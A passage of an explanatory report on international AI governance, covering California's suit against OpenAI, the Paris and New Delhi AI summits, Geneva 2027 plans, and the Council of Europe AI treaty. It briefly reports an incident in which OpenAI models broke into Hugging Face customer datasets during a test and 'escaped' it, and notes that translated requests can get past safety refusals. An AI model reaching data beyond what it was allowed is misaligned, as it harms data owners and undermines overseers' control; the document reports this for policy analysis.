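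Bonta is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be only $400,000, but it could be far higher if the court counted every misled customer. The court orders he wants probably matter more, because they would force OpenAI to change how it tests models and to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

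Suits like this one could also give promises legal force without a new AI law. A company that tells customers it tests its models under strict control can face a deception claim if it does not, even if it never signed a pledge. If Bonta wins on this point, companies will have more reason to keep their public safety promises and to make fewer of them.

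## The Paris and New Delhi summits

The AI summits began as a place for governments to coordinate against threats from advanced AI, according to TIME magazine. Their focus shifted while legislators in California and Brussels were turning safety promises into law. France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and India called the next one, a year later, the AI Impact Summit. By then the main subject was how to spread AI to more people and countries. Far more governments signed up than at Bletchley, but they promised less about severe risks.

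### What governments signed in Paris

Participants from more than 100 countries met on 10 and 11 February 2025. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published their joint statement, which sets six priorities:

- wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides
- AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
- innovation without too much market concentration
- good effects on work and jobs
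- AI that is sustainable "for people and the planet"
- better coordination of international governance

The signatories also called for a global reflection on AI that covers human rights, gender equality, linguistic diversity, consumer protection and intellectual property. As at earlier summits, they dealt only with civil uses of AI, according to a note in Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025).

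The Paris statement has one short paragraph on safety, in which the governments "commend" the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note" the companies' voluntary commitments. The companies that made commitments at Seoul had agreed to publish safety frameworks by the time the Paris summit opened, but the governments did not record which of them had done so. The word "risks" appears only once in the statement, in a promise to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity".

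Fifty-eight countries signed the statement, along with the European Union and the African Union Commission. The signatories included China, India and every G7 member except the United States and Britain, which refused for nearly opposite reasons. Britain said the statement gave too little clarity on global governance and did not go far enough on national security, according to Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India. They base their account of the American position on Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit. Vance wanted governments to talk about AI's opportunities and thought Europe's heavy regulation could hold back innovation. He also mocked "hand-wringing about safety", a phrase quoted in Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026).

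Britain's complaint fits the Paris statement, which contains nothing on cybersecurity or biotechnology. Governments at Bletchley had been especially concerned about both.

A month before the summit, Dennis, Clifford and colleagues set three tests for it in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*: it should secure the future of the series, involve senior Americans and Chinese, and show progress on the safety commitments. The series continued, and Vance attended, though the US government would not sign the summit statement. Most of the companies that had made the safety commitments in Seoul had not fully met them.

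### The bodies launched in Paris

The largest project was a "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator" to support shared data, open models, auditing, computing power and training. It took the name Current AI and started with $400 million in pledges from the French government, foundations and companies. The statement sets no target or date for it, so outsiders have no agreed way to judge whether it is succeeding.

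Other promises were easier to check. According to Climate Action, Fatih Birol, head of the International Energy Agency, announced that an observatory on AI's use of electricity would open on 10 April 2025. The agency opened it on time. The governments only "recognize the need" for a network of observatories on jobs, which commits nobody to building one. They also reaffirmed that they would start a UN dialogue and a scientific panel on AI. The UN General Assembly created both six months later, but its members had already agreed to them in 2024, so the Paris summit probably made little difference.

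None of these projects appears in the declaration that governments endorsed in New Delhi a year later. India's working groups had produced new platforms and guidelines. Each host has largely chosen its own agenda, so one summit's projects can easily go unmentioned at the next. *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a paper by AI governance researchers, argues that the improvised series should become more formally structured.

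### The seven themes of the New Delhi Declaration

The New Delhi summit was the first of the summits held in a developing country. India opened it to the public, so attendance was far higher than the roughly 150 people at Bletchley, with estimates ranging from 300,000 to 600,000 over five days. Brookings called it "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said he expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology over two years (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*).

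The declaration itself, which India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published, has a section for each of the summit's seven working groups.

| Theme | What the working group produced |
|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | A charter on affordable access to the basic resources for building AI |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons, a library of successful uses |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices |
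| Science | A network of research institutions |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge and practices |
| Human capital | Principles for retraining workers, and a guide to workforce development |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles for energy-efficient AI, and a guide to infrastructure |

The governments "take note of" most of these products and "recognize" the rest. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in about two pages. At Bletchley governments "resolved" to do a few things, but that verb does not appear in this text. Taking note of the charter did not commit a government to endorsing it, and by April 2026 only 25 countries and organisations had done so, according to Singh and colleagues.

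Some of the products do exist, including the Global AI Impact Commons, which is online and has entries in a standard format covering results, costs and staffing. One entry describes Adalat AI, a system for Indian courtrooms that African courts are now trying out. Singh and colleagues like the idea of the Commons but think it needs permanent funding and an institution to run it. They also suggest adding failed projects, since a health ministry deciding what to buy would learn from those too.

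### Why the number of endorsers varies

Reports of how many governments endorsed the declaration differ mainly because more joined after the summit.

| Stage | Countries | Organisations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First announcement, 21 February | 86 | 2 | 88 |
| After Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined, 24 February | 89 | 2 | 91 |
| Final list | 90 | 2 | 92 |

The first row comes from Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), and the second from The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The second row's split between countries and organisations comes from EnterpriseAM. The two organisations are the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

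Some writers then counted the organisations as countries. The Free Press Journal used 91 "nations" in its headline, and Singh and colleagues list 92 countries and two organisations, although the 92 already included those two organisations.

### What 13 companies promised in New Delhi

On 19 February Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, two voluntary promises from AI developers. Thirteen companies joined, according to Singh and colleagues. *India's AI Trajectory* (2026), by the Washington consultancy The Asia Group, names 11 of them: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket. All seven foreign companies had also made the Seoul commitments.

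The first promise is to publish statistics on how people use the companies' AI systems, so that governments can judge the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. Kumar (2026) writes in *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?* that the companies would anonymize and combine the data, and could publish it directly or through international collaborations. The Asia Group reports that the deadline is the next AI summit, which is in June 2027.

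The second commitment is to improve how AI is tested in different languages and cultures. Companies would work with governments and local groups on datasets, benchmarks and expertise for languages that existing tests neglect. They keep "flexibility in the choice of tools and evaluation methodologies", according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026). The promise has no reported deadline, and it would be hard to tell when a company had kept it.

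Nobody has an official duty to check either one. The Asia Group expected companies to report their progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima reporting system, but nobody verifies those reports, and Meta has never filed one. The nonprofit Partnership on AI promised in *Building Momentum* to track the commitments from all the summits before the Geneva summit.

Some companies were already doing what they promised on usage data. Anthropic had published an index of how its customers use Claude since February 2025, and OpenAI released a large study of ChatGPT use that September. Like Larkfield, the hypothetical company from earlier, Anthropic could keep the promise by continuing what it was already doing.

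The pledge on languages has been followed by some guidance, but not yet by results. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), published in July, less than five months after the pledge, cites it. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The forum, whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, found that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover only 10 to 20 of the world's 7,000 or more languages. Tests for weapons and cyberattacks are especially concentrated in English.

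This matters for severe risks as well as for fairness. A model that refuses a request in English may answer it when it is translated into a language in which the model has had little safety training. It is often unclear whether the model or the filter around it failed, so the forum wants developers to test the two separately. It also advises them to use native speakers who know the technical subject, because translated English tests can miss dangers that depend on local conditions. Such people are scarce, which is one reason to doubt that progress will be quick.

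Reactions to the pledge were mixed. Stuart Russell told Nolan that "any commitments at all is a good sign" and hoped they would lead to binding agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute said people in the corridors had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control with more urgency than ever, yet none of it reached the official outcome. The companies in New Delhi added nothing to their Seoul promises on risk thresholds or stopping, and governments did not ask them to account for those promises.

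### From "catastrophic harm" to "security aspects"

Singh and colleagues counted references to AI safety in each summit's declaration. The trend is clear, even though their Paris count generously includes the word "safe" and the title of the Bletchley summit.

| | Bletchley, 2023 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| References to safety | 15 | 6 | 0 |
| Wording on danger | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "risks of AI to information integrity" | "potential security aspects" |
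| Present-day concerns | Bias, privacy, fairness and others | Human rights, gender equality, consumer protection and others | Energy use, workers' skills |
| Countries endorsing | 28 | 58 | 90 |
| African countries among them | 3 | 7 | 12 |
| United States | Yes | No | Yes |
| China | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In New Delhi the governments wrote that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". They supported "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation". The text does not contain the words "risk" or "harm", and it does not identify any particular danger, such as biological weapons, or any type of model that might pose one.

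### Did safety lose out because more countries joined?

The summit texts said less about safety as the list of countries grew, and by New Delhi the governments no longer repeated even the concerns they had agreed on in 2023. This partly supports the reading that the summits traded safety for membership, but the texts don't show that governments weakened the safety language to attract more countries.

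The new members are less likely to have caused this. Brazil, China, India and Kenya had all accepted the Bletchley wording. Of the 58 countries that signed in Paris, 51 also endorsed the New Delhi text, so mostly the same governments agreed to six references to safety in Paris and none in New Delhi a year later. The ministers who let their Seoul plan on risk thresholds lapse were a much smaller group.

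The hosts and the United States are a better explanation. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft that EU officials circulated on 10 February, already has the same passage on security as the final text, so negotiators had settled it at least nine days before the leaders met. India's working group had earlier proposed an "AI Safety Commons", which the draft calls the "Trusted AI Commons". DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) treats the new name as a sign of unresolved differences between governments. The drafts don't show who wanted the word "safety" removed. But Vance had ridiculed it in Paris, and Washington had since dropped it from the name of its AI institute, so a host who wanted an American signature had good reason to avoid it.

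Britain's decisions are harder to explain. It declined to sign the Paris statement on the grounds that it had too little on global governance and national security, then endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which had less on both.

Safety was still discussed in New Delhi. Yoshua Bengio presented the International AI Safety Report, and several sessions dealt with how to test models that were too capable for existing benchmarks. Brookings concluded that safety remained a practical problem of testing and standards. Specialists continue that work, but the summit no longer puts pressure on governments or companies to make new commitments on severe risks.

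### Did New Delhi give most countries what they wanted?

On the other reading, development, access and present harms were always the main concern of most countries, and Bletchley reflected the worries of the few that build frontier models. The claim about priorities is well supported. Brookings attributes the shift to a widespread desire to share in AI and a fear that high costs, regulation or unsuitable systems would shut countries out. For a government with overcrowded hospitals and too few teachers, a tool that works in the local language may well be more urgent than the thresholds in an American company's safety framework.

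The New Delhi text falls short on those priorities, though. On access, the governments recognise the importance of making AI resources affordable but commit no money or computing power. The United States and China together control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to Nolan, but the declaration does not mention this concentration. It also omits the $3 billion global fund on AI that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for at the summit.

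The New Delhi declaration gives present harms even less attention. It does not contain the terms "bias", "privacy", "discrimination" or "human rights". Nolan credits it with ambitions for ethical safeguards and transparency, but neither "ethical" nor "transparency" is in the text. The Paris statement had covered many of these concerns. Between Paris and New Delhi, the governments dropped most of the language on rights along with the language on safety, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were making room for present harms.

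Although the New Delhi list is broader, it does not include Nigeria, which had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, or South Africa, which signed in Paris.

Supporters can argue that a text endorsed by both Washington and Beijing is worth having. It brought the United States back after its refusal in Paris, and a summit without the leading AI power cannot do much about frontier models. Brookings thought the endorsement might show some American openness to voluntary cooperation. But the same week, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI. India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance meant to reduce dependence on Chinese supply chains. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* quotes an attendee who described Chinese participation as "almost nonexistent", partly because the dates clashed with Chinese New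 Year.

The two countries had also endorsed a joint text at Bletchley in 2023, where they agreed that AI could cause catastrophic harm, a substantive point that either might have resisted. In 2026 they agreed that AI should benefit everyone and that security matters, which is a less valuable agreement about AI. Endorsing the 2026 text kept the summits going as a meeting place, which has some value if a later host wants to attempt something harder.

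### What Switzerland plans for Geneva

Switzerland will host the fifth summit on 21 and 22 June 2027 at Palexpo, Geneva's exhibition centre, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities: AI as a source of prosperity for all, and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI". The second priority brings back the word "safe", which was missing from New Delhi, although "safe use" could refer to a hospital's choice of software as easily as to a frontier model.

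The Federal Council appointed Fabiola Gianotti to lead the work as its delegate. She is a physicist who ran CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025. She will shape the summit's direction, bring in senior participants and help find initiatives it could launch. The environment, transport, energy and communications department leads the preparations. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups can take part beforehand in "Road to Geneva" events, according to BAKOM.

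The main event should cost about 6 million Swiss francs. The government has promised that sponsors will not influence the agenda or political outcomes. This is a sensible precaution, because participants compared an earlier summit to a trade fair.

Swiss politicians and organisations disagree about how ambitious the Geneva summit should be. Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of parliament, wants concrete results. Andrey (2026), in *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen*, calls for standards, independent testing and an international basis for handling extreme risks, as already exists for nuclear energy, large banks and dangerous chemicals. He points out that developers still largely test their own models. He proposes that Switzerland's national institute for cybersecurity testing become an independent examiner of AI, and that Geneva become the place where international rules for the riskiest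 AI systems are negotiated, as Basel is for banks. A motion backed by every parliamentary group demands this kind of ambition and the money for it. Andrey says the government hesitated at first but now recommends that parliament accept the motion.

Others have more modest hopes. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) summarises a roundtable in April whose participants thought Switzerland's strength lay in bringing people together and wanted practical tools that would remain useful after the summit. The business association digitalswitzerland is preparing a side event and a national action plan to promote Swiss AI as trustworthy.

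Independent testing could link the two camps and appeal to poorer countries. Singh and colleagues suggest an institution modelled on CERN to audit AI models worldwide, since few governments outside the richest can afford to do it themselves. It would cost far more than a two-day conference, and developers would have to hand over their models, which the largest American companies now share mainly with their own government. Switzerland would find it even harder to get the United States to accept an agreement on extreme risks if the American position has not changed since New Delhi.

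Geneva will be the first summit since Paris at which a company promise falls due. The companies that signed in New Delhi should have published their usage statistics by then, and anyone can check whether they did. The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). If governments leave the companies' promise off the agenda in Geneva, the Emirates will be free to start again with a new list of commitments.

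## The Council of Europe's treaty on AI

The Council of Europe's convention is the first binding international treaty on AI. A government that joins must carry it out or formally leave, whereas a summit host can let its predecessor's promises lapse. In late October 2026 the convention was still not in force, and only the European Union had ratified it. The text also gives governments a great deal of freedom, especially in how they deal with private companies, which build nearly all of the most capable models.

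The Council of Europe, the human rights organisation behind the treaty, was founded in 1949. Its members are the 27 EU countries and 19 others, including Britain, Norway, Turkey and Ukraine. They have agreed on more than 200 treaties and related texts, according to Europewatchdog's *Council of Europe Treaties*. They also set up the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against governments under the European Convention on Human Rights. Non-member countries can join some of the treaties, as the United States did with the one on cybercrime.

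### How the negotiators arrived at the text

In May 2019 the Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, decided to examine whether AI needed its own legal framework. A committee reported in December 2020 and described two kinds of treaty: an ordinary convention, which would impose concrete duties and give people specific rights, and a framework convention, which would set out broad principles and leave each country to decide how to apply them. The ministers chose a framework convention. The committee had seen three advantages in this approach: detailed rules might be premature, rigid rules might obstruct innovation, and more governments would agree to be bound by loose rules.

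Negotiations ran from 2022 to March 2024. In the explanatory report that accompanies the treaty, the Council of Europe (2024) lists 11 states from outside the organisation that took part, including Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, Mexico and the United States. The EU negotiated too, and 68 representatives of civil society and industry attended as observers. (The explanatory report is a guide to what the drafters meant, but it is not an authoritative interpretation.)

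*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Stoyanova, 2025) compares the treaty's published drafts and finds that the negotiators lowered the level of protection. The first draft, from June 2022, would have applied to AI systems used by public bodies or companies. It also gave people specific rights, such as access to the relevant records and human review of decisions. In the July 2023 draft, the negotiators removed the direct coverage of companies and most of these rights.

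The July 2023 draft would still have given people the right to know that they are dealing with a machine, and the option of dealing with a human instead "where appropriate". The final text only requires governments to "seek to ensure" that people are notified, "as appropriate for the context".

It is hard to establish which governments wanted these changes because a drafting group dealt with the most contentious points in confidential meetings. Critics cited by Stoyanova say that the United States and other non-member states weakened the safeguards and got civil society groups excluded from the drafting. This is difficult to prove or refute, and when Stoyanova asked for the governments' positions in 2025, the secretariat replied that they were not public. Such confidentiality is normal for Council of Europe treaties. The negotiating committee's chair, Thomas Schneider, defended it by saying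 that delegates must be able to take positions without being quoted in public.

Some disagreements lasted almost to the end of the negotiations. A Council of Europe draft from December 2023 still had rival versions of a passage on privacy in square brackets. The negotiators finished in March 2024, the ministers adopted the text that May, and it opened for signature in September.

### The duties, chapter by chapter

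The treaty has 36 articles in eight chapters (Council of Europe, 2024). The first chapter defines AI and sets the treaty's scope, and the last deals with signature, amendment and similar matters. The six chapters between them contain the duties.

| Chapter | What a party must do |
|---|---|
| II. General obligations (Articles 4–5) | Keep AI consistent with its human rights obligations, and try to protect courts, elections and public debate |
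| III. Principles (6–13) | Apply principles of dignity, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability and safe innovation |
| IV. Remedies (14–15) | Give people a way to contest AI-related violations of their rights, with the information they need to do so |
| V. Risk and impact management (16) | Have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks throughout a system's life |
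| VI. Implementation (17–22) | Take account of children and people with disabilities, consult the public on important questions, and promote digital skills |
| VII. Follow-up and cooperation (23–26) | Report to the other parties, exchange information with them and appoint an independent overseer at home |

Many of these articles require a party to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a government that already has suitable laws can comply by keeping them. According to the explanatory report, the measures can also be administrative guidance, court decisions or texts with no legal force. The drafters wanted governments to apply existing human rights when AI is involved, and did not intend to create new ones.

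Stoyanova argues that this abstract wording does not weaken the obligations, because a party's measures must be consistent with human rights law, which can be demanding. The argument is more convincing for members of the Council of Europe, which are subject to the European Court of Human Rights, than for Canada, Japan or the United States, which are not.

The negotiators also ruled out all reservations (formal statements by which a state excludes itself from part of a treaty) except one for federal states. Such a ban usually makes a treaty stricter, but this treaty's wording is so flexible that governments have less need for reservations.

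### An AI system that decides benefits

Suppose a welfare office in a country that has joined the treaty buys an AI system, run by a private contractor, to pick out suspicious claims for housing benefit. The system gives a claimant named Ana a high fraud score, and the office stops her payments.

The treaty's duties apply in full even though a company operates the system, because the company acts on the office's behalf. Under Article 16, the country should already have had measures to assess, document and monitor the risks to claimants' rights. It must also require testing before first use "where appropriate". If those tests had shown that the system wrongly flagged foreign-born claimants more often than others, Article 10, on equality, would require the country to deal with this in some way.

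Ana might first ask a chatbot on the office's website about her missing payment. The office would probably have to tell her that she is talking to a chatbot, since the explanatory report gives almost exactly this example.

Article 14 matters most when someone wants to challenge a decision that a public office made using an AI system. The country must ensure that the person can get enough information to contest the decision and can complain to a competent authority. Article 15 adds procedural safeguards, which the treaty's explanatory report says should include human oversight. An official might check the system's recommendation before the office acts on it, or review the case afterwards, and would need the training and authority to do so properly.

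Ana has less protection than this summary suggests, because each country decides when several of these duties apply. Article 14 covers only systems that could "significantly affect human rights", and her right to an explanation depends on whether AI made or "substantially informed" the decision. The office could argue that an official decided her case and considered the score as one of ten factors. If that argument is valid under national law, Ana may never learn why the system flagged her.

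A person cannot take a breach of the AI treaty to an international court. Someone who has lost in the courts of a Council of Europe member state could go to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, but would have to show a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court often refers to other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets that convention, and Stoyanova thinks the AI treaty's principles could still guide it on how human rights law applies to AI. If so, the treaty could have more effect through court judgments than through new legislation.

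### Who checks on the governments

The parties will supervise one another through a conference of their representatives. Each must report within two years of becoming a party, and then periodically, on what it has done to apply the treaty to public bodies and private companies. If the treaty entered into force on 1 May 2027, the first reports would be due by 1 May 2029.

The conference can recommend how to interpret the treaty, suggest amendments and help to settle disputes. Its recommendations are not binding, it has no fixed timetable for meetings, and it cannot punish a party or hear a complaint from someone like Ana. The Council of Europe's treaty on human trafficking has a stronger system, in which independent experts visit countries and publish what they find.

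Each party must also have at least one domestic overseer with enough power, expertise and money. Article 26 requires this body to act "independently and impartially", although the explanatory report allows it to be part of a government body that assesses or supervises AI, so long as it has enough distance from those it oversees. This overseer is more important to Ana than the conference, because a well-funded data protection authority could inspect the welfare office's system, whereas the conference might only read a summary of national policy several years later.

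### What Article 3 asks of private companies

Under Article 3, all the duties described above apply to public authorities and to private companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, a party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, either by applying the treaty's duties to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and it can change the declaration later.

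By October 2026 three of the 21 signatories had made declarations about companies, according to the Dutch Treaty Database.

| Signatory | Date | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 5 September 2024 | Apply the treaty's duties to private companies |
| Ukraine | 15 May 2025 | Take other appropriate measures, which it does not name |
| European Union | 15 May 2026 | Apply the treaty's duties through the AI Act, with help from other EU laws |

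The EU's declaration is the most informative, because anyone can read the AI Act and see what companies have to do. Ukraine has not committed to a particular approach. If a private recruitment firm uses AI to reject job applicants, then under the EU's choice the treaty's duties on information, complaints and risk assessment apply, and the AI Act and other EU laws have to put them into effect. Ukraine could pass a similar law, but it could also try to meet its obligation with guidance for employers or an industry code.

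Norway's declaration is as firm as the EU's but cites no law. Stoyanova finds the two options hard to tell apart in practice, because the explanatory report gives parties much latitude under both. A party may not need new legislation, and "voluntary measures" can be enough. A government could therefore try to meet a binding treaty duty by pointing to unenforceable company promises, perhaps including those made in Seoul.

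The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe objected to this arrangement before the ministers adopted the text. It had said since 2020 that a treaty on AI should cover private companies. On 18 April 2024 it approved the draft unanimously but regretted the imbalance between public and private users, according to Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe votes in favour*. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* called this difference a potentially significant loophole.

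The defence of Article 3 is that a stricter version might have attracted fewer countries, and the wish to attract more was one reason for choosing a framework. The drafters also expected that governments which do not apply the treaty's duties to companies would develop their approach over time. Stoyanova adds that a party to the treaty must still act on the risks from companies, much as European human rights law already requires governments to protect people from harm by private actors. A government that did nothing would be in breach of the treaty.

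I think the critics have the stronger argument about the most capable AI. Welfare offices and police forces mostly buy their AI from companies, and the most important decisions about a frontier model are made long before a public authority uses it. The treaty has little effect on those decisions unless a country chooses to regulate them. The compromise makes more sense for the treaty's original concern, which was that governments would misuse AI against their own people.

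### Security, defence and research

Three kinds of activity fall partly or wholly outside the treaty. The national security exemption is probably the most important, since it includes work that a company does for an intelligence agency. A party does not have to apply the treaty to AI used to protect its national security interests, on the understanding that it respects international law and its own democratic institutions. The treaty still covers ordinary police work, including work on threats to public security, unless national security is also at stake.

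The treaty excludes national defence without any such condition. The drafters had little choice, because the Council of Europe's founding statute has kept defence out of the organisation's work since 1949. They took the wording of the exclusion from that statute. Other international law, such as the laws of war, still applies to military AI.

The published papers do not show which governments asked for the security exemption. In the preamble, the signatories oppose the use of AI for arbitrary surveillance and censorship, but a government that spies on its critics is likely to call this national security and claim the exemption. The drafters answered that older human rights treaties still apply, and under them any interference with people's rights must be lawful, necessary and proportionate. This answer is reasonable where a court can enforce those treaties, but elsewhere the AI treaty would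 have been more useful without the exemption.

The research exemption covers systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That condition could apply to the break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models reached customer datasets during a test. If those datasets held personal information, the test interfered with people's privacy and would fall within the treaty's scope, even though nobody had planned the break-in.

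The same incident could eventually cause trouble for the EU, which intends to carry out the treaty only through the AI Act and its other existing laws. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. If a court ruled that it does not, the EU would have to rely on data protection law or some other law to meet its treaty obligation in such cases.

### Which countries could bring it into force

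The treaty needs four more ratifications to enter into force, at least three from Council of Europe member states. Albania's signature on 15 June 2026 brought the number of signatories to 21, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The Dutch record of 23 October showed no further signatures or ratifications.

Some websites nevertheless say that the treaty is already in force. An update dated August 2025 to Werner's (2024) *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* said that the treaty had enough ratifications and would take effect on 1 November 2025, and listed Britain, France and Norway among the countries that had ratified it. According to the Dutch record, none of the three has ratified the treaty, and France has not signed it. In September 2025, Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* still described the five ratifications as a requirement to be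 met.

EU countries are unlikely to supply the missing three. The treaty is open to them as members of the Council of Europe, but the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) states that "only the Union should become a party". The reasoning is that the treaty covers much the same ground as the AI Act, and only the EU can conclude international agreements that could affect common EU rules.

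The treaty does not fix how many votes each party has in the conference. The parties must agree on that by consensus, in rules of procedure due within a year of the treaty's entry into force. The EU wants 27 votes, one for each of its member states. If it does not get them, the European Commission should propose that the member states join the treaty as well.

Other governments may well resist giving the EU 27 votes. If the treaty started with the EU and four other parties with one vote each, the EU would hold 27 of the 31 votes (87%). Even if all the other current signatories joined, it would hold 27 of 47, still a majority. But this dispute can only become pressing after the treaty enters into force, so it will not lead to the first ratifications.

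The three must therefore come from the 19 members outside the EU. Fifteen of these have signed:

- Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which belong to the EU's single market
- Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Ukraine, all of which have applied to join the EU
- Andorra, Armenia, San Marino, Switzerland and the United Kingdom

Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey have not signed. The fourth ratification could come from any of them or from a signatory outside Europe, such as Canada or Japan, which both signed on the second day of the Paris summit.

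The first group probably has the easiest task. These countries normally adopt EU rules for the single market, and a government already planning to introduce most of the AI Act would need little extra law for the treaty. Countries that hope to join the EU have a similar reason to align with its rules. But neither reason makes ratification urgent, and two years after the treaty opened for signature, none of the 15 had ratified it.

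The pace of signing has slowed. The treaty gained ten signatories on the first day and seven more within a year, but only four between September 2025 and October 2026. Of the 11 states outside the Council of Europe that helped negotiate the text, six have not signed: Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru. China and India did not take part in the negotiations, so they could join only after the treaty enters into force, and only if every existing party agreed to invite them.

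### The American signature

The United States signed on the first day, under President Biden. It has made no declaration about private companies, but would have to make one if it ratified.

US ratification looks very unlikely under the Trump administration, which rejects global governance of AI. Treaties normally need approval by two-thirds of the Senate, which even a sympathetic president can find hard to get. The United States took almost five years to ratify the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention. But the government has not withdrawn its signature from the AI treaty, so a later administration could take it up without starting again.

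American ratification might change less than people expect. The government could choose "other appropriate measures" for companies and cite the voluntary testing framework it agreed with developers in 2026. It could also use the reservation for federal countries, which limits a central government's duties in matters that its states control. If a benefits office like Ana's belonged to an American state, the federal government might only have to send that state a favourable opinion of the treaty's rules and encourage it to follow them.

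The treaty can affect American developers even if the United States does not ratify it, because a party must address risks from AI within its own territory, wherever the developer is based. The EU already does this through the AI Act. Smaller countries will find this harder, because a developer can more easily stay out of a small market than comply with its rules.

### What would change for a country that joins

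The treaty would change very little for the EU at first. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) finds that the treaty's principles are "to a large extent" already in the AI Act, usually in more detail. The two texts define AI in nearly the same way and exclude similar activities. European Interest describes the treaty as a global baseline and EU law as a higher standard.

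The treaty could matter more if the EU weakens its own rules. A future parliament can amend the AI Act, but once the treaty is in force, the EU would still have to provide a basic level of protection and report to the other parties on how it does so. The wording is loose enough to allow a good deal of deregulation, but probably not to let the EU leave people with no way to challenge a decision.

The EU may provide an early test of this. The AI Act treats systems that decide on public benefits as high-risk, and the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, to December 2027. If the treaty entered into force on 1 May 2027, it would bind the EU for seven months before those duties applied. During that time the EU would have to rely mainly on data protection and anti-discrimination law to protect someone in Ana's position.

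A country with no AI law would have more to do, but it might not need to pass a new law. If it already has data protection rules, a ban on discrimination and courts that review official decisions, these would cover much of the treaty's third and fourth chapters. They might go further in some respects, because, as Stoyanova points out, the Council of Europe's updated data protection convention contains more specific individual rights than its AI treaty.

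The likely gaps are in risk assessment, documentation and oversight. Ordinary equality law lets Ana complain after the system has treated her unfairly, but it may not require the welfare office to look for the problem beforehand or keep records that would help her prove it. The government would need to introduce these requirements, at least for public bodies, and give an authority the power and money to check compliance. It would also have to decide what to do about companies and explain its decision to the other parties to the treaty.

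The treaty's largest effect would therefore probably be on public administration in countries that have general rights laws but no system for assessing AI. This is still a forecast, because no government has yet had to report on what it has done, and a country that changes its laws before ratifying may be doing so mainly to match the AI Act.

### Severe risks from frontier AI

The treaty does not mention frontier AI, general-purpose models, biological weapons or loss of control. It sets no risk thresholds and does not require any developer to publish a safety framework or let outsiders test a model. The explanatory report lists the Bletchley Declaration and the G7's Hiroshima code among the texts the negotiators considered, but the treaty's articles do not include the concern about catastrophic harm.

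Some of the treaty's duties could still apply to catastrophic risks. A model that helped someone kill thousands of people would threaten the right to life, so a party arguably has to address that risk under Articles 3 and 16. The articles also require attention to a harm's severity and probability, and a catastrophe would be among the most severe harms. The explanatory report's commentary on human oversight mentions built-in limits that an AI system cannot override, but only as a safeguard for people affected by its decisions.

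These duties would be weakest where severe risks are greatest. Most frontier developers are private companies, and each party can choose its own measures for the private sector. Much of the danger arises during development and testing, where the research exemption may apply. Governments also often treat AI help with weapons or cyberattacks as a matter of national security, which the treaty doesn't require them to cover. A party that arranged a few voluntary commitments and funded a testing institute could plausibly claim to have complied.

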